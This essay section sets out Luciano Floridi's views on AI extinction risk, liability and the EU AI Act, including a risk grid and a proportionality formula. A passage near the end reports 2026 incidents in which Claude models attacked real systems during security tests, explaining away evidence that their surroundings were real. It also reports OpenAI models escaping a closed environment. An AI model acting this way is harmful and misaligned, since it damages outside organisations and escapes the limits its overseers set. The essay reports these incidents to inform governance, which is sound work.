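One result does fit Floridi's claim. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce the drop, and its estimate was slightly positive. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

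A test of campaign messages supports the same conclusion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes how 1,063 respondents reacted to different warnings about AI. Extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. A message that moves so few people is unlikely to distract them from other warnings. The result still gives Floridi some support, because it suggests that campaigners for AI regulation would do better to talk about the harms he cares about.

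Neither study can show whether talk of extinction affects funding or lawmaking. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a foundation can spend each dollar only once, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. Reading five headlines also differs from living through years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to compare grants, hearings and bills before and after the 2023 warnings, and estimate what would have happened without them.

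### Longtermism and the people alive now

Some critics think the worry about extinction comes from longtermism, which can make almost any present suffering look small beside a vast future. The philosopher Émile Torres has argued this at length. Floridi does not seem to have written about longtermism by name. He does not dismiss future people, since he told the Brazilian philosophers that he wants later generations to look back on ours with gratitude. His complaint in 2020 was that people already suffering were being neglected.

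About 8 billion people are alive today. If p is the probability that AI kills everyone, the expected number of deaths is p times 8 billion, even without counting future generations. That is 800 million deaths if p is 10%, and 80,000 if p is 0.001%. These figures are averages over possible futures, and in any one of them either everyone dies this way or no one does.

Hubinger's estimate therefore implies more than 800 million expected deaths within a decade. Hoes and Gilardi cite an older survey of machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. That implies 400 million expected deaths if such AI arrives.

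Floridi uses clean water as an example. The World Health Organization attributed about 1.4 million deaths in 2019 to unsafe water, sanitation and hygiene, which would be 14 million over ten years. If p were above roughly 0.2%, expected deaths from AI over the decade would be higher than that. At 0.001%, they would be lower than the deaths from unsafe water in a month, and Floridi would be right about which problem is bigger.

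Longtermism changes the result most when the probability of extinction is tiny. If we count the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives in Bostrom's estimate, even a 0.001% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 billion lives, and the needs of people without clean water will always count for less in such comparisons. Floridi's objection is strong against that reasoning, but much weaker against someone who thinks the probability is 5% and counts only people already born.

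However, the size of a danger does not settle where additional money should go. Engineers know how to supply clean water, but nobody knows how much a given sum would lower the risk from AI. A donor who accepted Hubinger's figure could still reasonably give to water projects, but would find it harder to call the warning a distraction.

The value of p also matters for Floridi's opposition to slowing AI down. In the headline of Fontevecchia's interview, he says that we should instead take AI on board in an intelligent and critical way. He told Cantarini in 2023 that innovation is like the accelerator of a car and regulation like the steering wheel, which decides where the car goes and not how fast. But drivers also slow down when they doubt that the steering works. If p is 10%, a six-month pause that removed only a hundredth of the danger would save 8 million lives in expectation. If p is 0.001%,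 the same pause would save 800, and delaying one good medicine by six months could easily cause more deaths than that.

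## What would Floridi and the Yale center have governments do instead?

Floridi wants governments to regulate what AI already does to people, and to hold the people behind each system responsible. Much of this is now European law, partly because of his work on expert panels. The law also covers the possibility that people lose control of an AI model, a risk he gives little weight.

### The harms Floridi puts first

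In his interviews, Floridi worries mainly about biased systems, unclear accountability, control of data, concentrated power and environmental cost. He is much less worried about mass unemployment. He told ISSNAF that Amazon first attributed its cuts of about 30,000 office jobs mainly to AI, then said AI was not the reason for most of them. He expects jobs to change more than disappear, and thinks governments should plan how to share income if people end up working less.

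Floridi told Cantarini that he wants stricter limits on "legitimate interest", a ground on which European law lets a business use personal data without asking, and on "fair use", the exception that AI companies invoke when they train models on copyrighted work. He compares companies with the shopkeeper of his grandmother's day, who kept a notebook of what each customer bought. Both might appeal to legitimate interest, but a company with such records on millions of people can use them to influence what those people buy and how they vote.

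He also separates old risks that AI amplifies, such as surveillance, discrimination and inequality, from new ones that it introduces. Governments already have laws against many of the old harms, and often need only to enforce them when AI makes those harms faster and cheaper to commit. A new risk may need a new law. Floridi's account of AI as agency without intelligence suggests one such risk, which is that a machine can now make decisions that used to require a person but cannot be held responsible for them.

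### Who answers for a machine?

Floridi told ISSNAF: "The task can be delegated. The responsibility cannot". He stressed that he meant "cannot" and not "may not". Something that understands nothing cannot answer for what it did, regardless of any contract, so a rule against blaming machines would be irrelevant. Responsibility therefore stays with the people who designed, bought and deployed the system, even when it is hard to tell which of them is responsible.

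Suppose a hospital's diagnostic program misses skin cancer in patients with dark skin. The developer chose the training pictures, the hospital chose the program, and the doctor trusted it. Floridi's principle rules out blaming the program, but a court would still have to decide which of the three is liable.

European law covers part of this. From 9 December 2026, member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence. However, people cannot claim under it for discrimination or a breach of privacy alone. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The new rules therefore do little about bias, one of the harms Floridi worries about most.

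### From AI4People to the AI Act

In 2018 Floridi chaired the scientific committee of AI4People, a European forum that published an ethical framework for AI. The framework had five principles, four of them from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. The fifth, explicability, requires that people can find out how a system works and who is responsible for it. The framework also made 20 recommendations, including one for a European agency to evaluate AI products, perhaps modeled on the one that evaluates medicines.

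The Commission's High-Level Expert Group, which included Floridi, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines kept four of the five principles, dropping the separate duty to do good, and turned them into seven requirements, such as human oversight, technical safety and accountability. Another member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the result "ethics washing" and complained that industry had helped remove the group's "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow.

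Both documents touched on the far future. AI4People noted an earlier warning about machines that repeatedly improve themselves. The guidelines included a short passage on longer-term concerns and mentioned superintelligence in a footnote.

Floridi says the guidelines became the ethical frame of the EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. This is true of the preamble, which restates the seven requirements as non-binding principles. The binding part is based more on European product safety law and sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants, need documentation, testing and human oversight. The main requirement for a chatbot is to disclose that it is a machine, and there are no special requirements for spam filters.

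### The Zeppelin

Floridi wants regulation and innovation to advance together, like two legs, rather than have companies innovate first and governments regulate later. His example, in the 2023 interview with Cantarini, is the Zeppelin. These airships carried passengers across the Atlantic under bags of highly flammable hydrogen. The *Hindenburg* caught fire in 1937, killing 36 people, and the business collapsed. Floridi thinks governments could have stepped in much earlier.

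The airship example fits badly with Floridi's advice not to slow AI down. Better steering would not have saved a hydrogen airship, and a sensible regulator would have grounded it. In the same answer, he said that people had to bomb two cities before deciding that nuclear weapons were a bad idea. Both examples support acting before a catastrophe, as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. He could reply that everyone knew hydrogen burned, whereas nobody has shown that superintelligence is coming, but he would then be accepting the case for precaution and disputing only the evidence.

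Floridi sees a moral need for worldwide rules on AI but strongly doubts that governments, which have not even agreed on the shape of an electric plug, will agree on binding ones.

### A method for measuring risk

The AI Act assigns risk levels mainly by field of use, so a carefully built system and a carelessly built one in the same field get the same level. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024), which Floridi co-authored, proposes judging each system in its actual setting. The paper discusses a draft of the Act, but its method does not depend on the details of the final text.

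They begin with a model that climate scientists use, which has four components:

1. **Hazard** is whatever could cause harm, such as poor training data or a system too opaque to check.
2. **Exposure** covers the people and values that the harm could reach.
3. **Vulnerability** is whatever makes those people easier to hurt, such as poverty or a lack of legal help.
4. **Response** means the safeguards already in place.

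Each component has several causes, which the authors call drivers. Drivers can add up, make each other worse, or trigger each other in a chain. Poor data is worse in an opaque system, for example, because nobody can spot the errors. An assessor also has to consider risks from outside the system, such as unclear liability, and risks that regulation itself creates, such as the loss of a useful tool.

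Hazards and safeguards determine how likely the harm is. Hazards, exposure and vulnerability determine how severe it would be. The assessor then reads the risk level from a grid:

| Severity | Likelihood 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
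| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

A second stage checks whether the restrictions at that level are proportionate. It uses a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × W<sub>x</sub>) / (C × W<sub>y</sub>)

Here I is how much the restrictions interfere with the value the system serves, and C is how important it is, in this case, to protect the competing value. W<sub>x</sub> and W<sub>y</sub> are the general weights of the two values. A ban scores 16 for interference, high-risk rules score 4, limited-risk rules 2 and minimal-risk rules 1. The authors accept any result from 1 to 4. Above 4, the restrictions interfere too much for what they protect, and below 1 they are too weak. The range deliberately favours safety, following a principle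 in British safety law that people must keep reducing a risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The worked example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its hazards include outdated records, which can make it overestimate the risk of reoffending for some ethnic groups. Defendants and their right to a defence are exposed to these hazards. Defendants are more vulnerable if they are poor or if the judge doesn't understand the software's limits. One response is a rule against using postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

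Suppose this assessment puts the software in the unacceptable class. A ban scores 16, and public safety, which the software is meant to serve, has a weight of 4. The competing principle is that courts should punish people only for what they are guilty of. It gets 4 for weight and 4 for importance here. The result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, so the ban just passes. If the competing principle's weight were 2, the result would be 8, and the authors would look for a milder category.

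However, high-risk rules also pass the test. With the other numbers unchanged, they give (4 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 1, which is inside the range. The test can reject a category, but here it can't settle whether to ban the software or allow it with safeguards. The final Act bans such predictions if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits, and treats others as high-risk. The authors accept that nobody can set official numbers for fundamental rights, and they offer the scores as an aid to judgement. The method does at least make an official write down which value was traded for which, so a defendant's lawyer could challenge the choice.

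The grid works much less well for catastrophes. A major harm with a likelihood below 20% counts as a limited risk, the same class as a chatbot. Under that rule, a system with a one in ten chance of killing everyone would need little more than a label. Novelli and colleagues did not design the grid for extinction, and they say that others might fill in some cells differently. Other safety regulators use far finer scales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, generally treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public.

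Rare events are also hard to estimate from past cases. There are no records of AI takeovers like the years of records courts have on reoffending. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that relying on retrospective assessment can lead to "major omissions" among high-priority risks.

The method could loosen regulation as well as tighten it, since a company could use it to contest a high-risk label. Some of the pressure for a more flexible Act comes from industry. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, questions whether the Act is as risk-based as claimed, and acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, a technology trade association. Researchers are still working out how to measure risk, and Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, find gaps in the available methods.

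Floridi and researchers at the Yale center have also studied who should enforce the Act. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, published in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* in 2025, Novelli, Floridi and three co-authors map the European and national bodies that share enforcement. They recommend closer coordination, so that companies don't face different rules in different countries.

### The intrusions of 2026

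In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Floridi does not seem to have commented on these cases, but they are a good test of his approach.

Anthropic found four incidents in which a Claude model attacked real systems while trying to finish an exercise. In each, the company had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

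At first the company's explanation was close to Floridi's view, because it treated the incidents as mistakes that people had made and had to correct. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as intended. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed the open connection, and the instructions had not specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

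By September, after a closer investigation, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now judged that the models had misbehaved by explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real and by pursuing the task recklessly. Investigators reran the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, from various points with the evidence edited. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

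Anthropic also built a simulated copy of that case and tried it on several models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company is cautious about how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

The finding of "recklessness" describes only what the model did when the evidence changed, so it doesn't require the model to understand anything. Floridi would probably still object to the word, because it sounds like a word for a person.

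Both views support better isolation of test environments, live monitoring, outside investigation and prompt reporting. A firm sceptic can agree with much of this. *Waiting for the AI Tartars* (2026), an Il Foglio column against AI doom-mongering, described a similar intrusion by two OpenAI models as cheating on an exam, but still called for independent assessments and certified test environments.

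They disagree about what to do when isolation fails or isn't the issue. OpenAI's models escaped a closed environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in a separate British government test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In such cases, safety depends on how the model itself behaves.

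Floridi could rightly answer that people also train the model, so they are still responsible for its behaviour. But when Anthropic searched the model's training for the origin of the biased reasoning, it could not find a single root cause. Liability gives a company a strong reason to fix such a fault, but its engineers may still not know how. Anthropic concludes that safety research needs time to catch up, and supports a coordinated, verifiable approach to the pace of frontier development. Floridi advises against trying to slow AI at all, and his approach offers no obvious way to deal with a fault that the people responsible don't yet know how to repair.

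### Can one law serve both concerns?

The AI Act already tries to do this. Alongside the four levels for uses of AI, it has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to public safety, rights or society that could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model can pose such a risk if its developers used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. The developers must then test it, reduce the risks they find, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The preamble mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves.

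A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

So a single law can address both a biased hiring program and an uncontrollable model, by regulating the first according to its use and the second according to its capabilities. The main duties are similar: find the danger, reduce it, keep records and report failures. The same experts can sometimes work on both. Researchers from the European AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, wrote *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) with staff from METR and Irregular, the firm that built Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

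The 2026 intrusions expose a weakness in the Act, though. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but it is unclear whether that covers a simulation that reached the real internet by accident. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but it has no clear power to stop a training run in California. People who fear loss of control care most about that stage, and regulating it would take the kind of international agreement that Floridi thinks is needed but doesn't expect.
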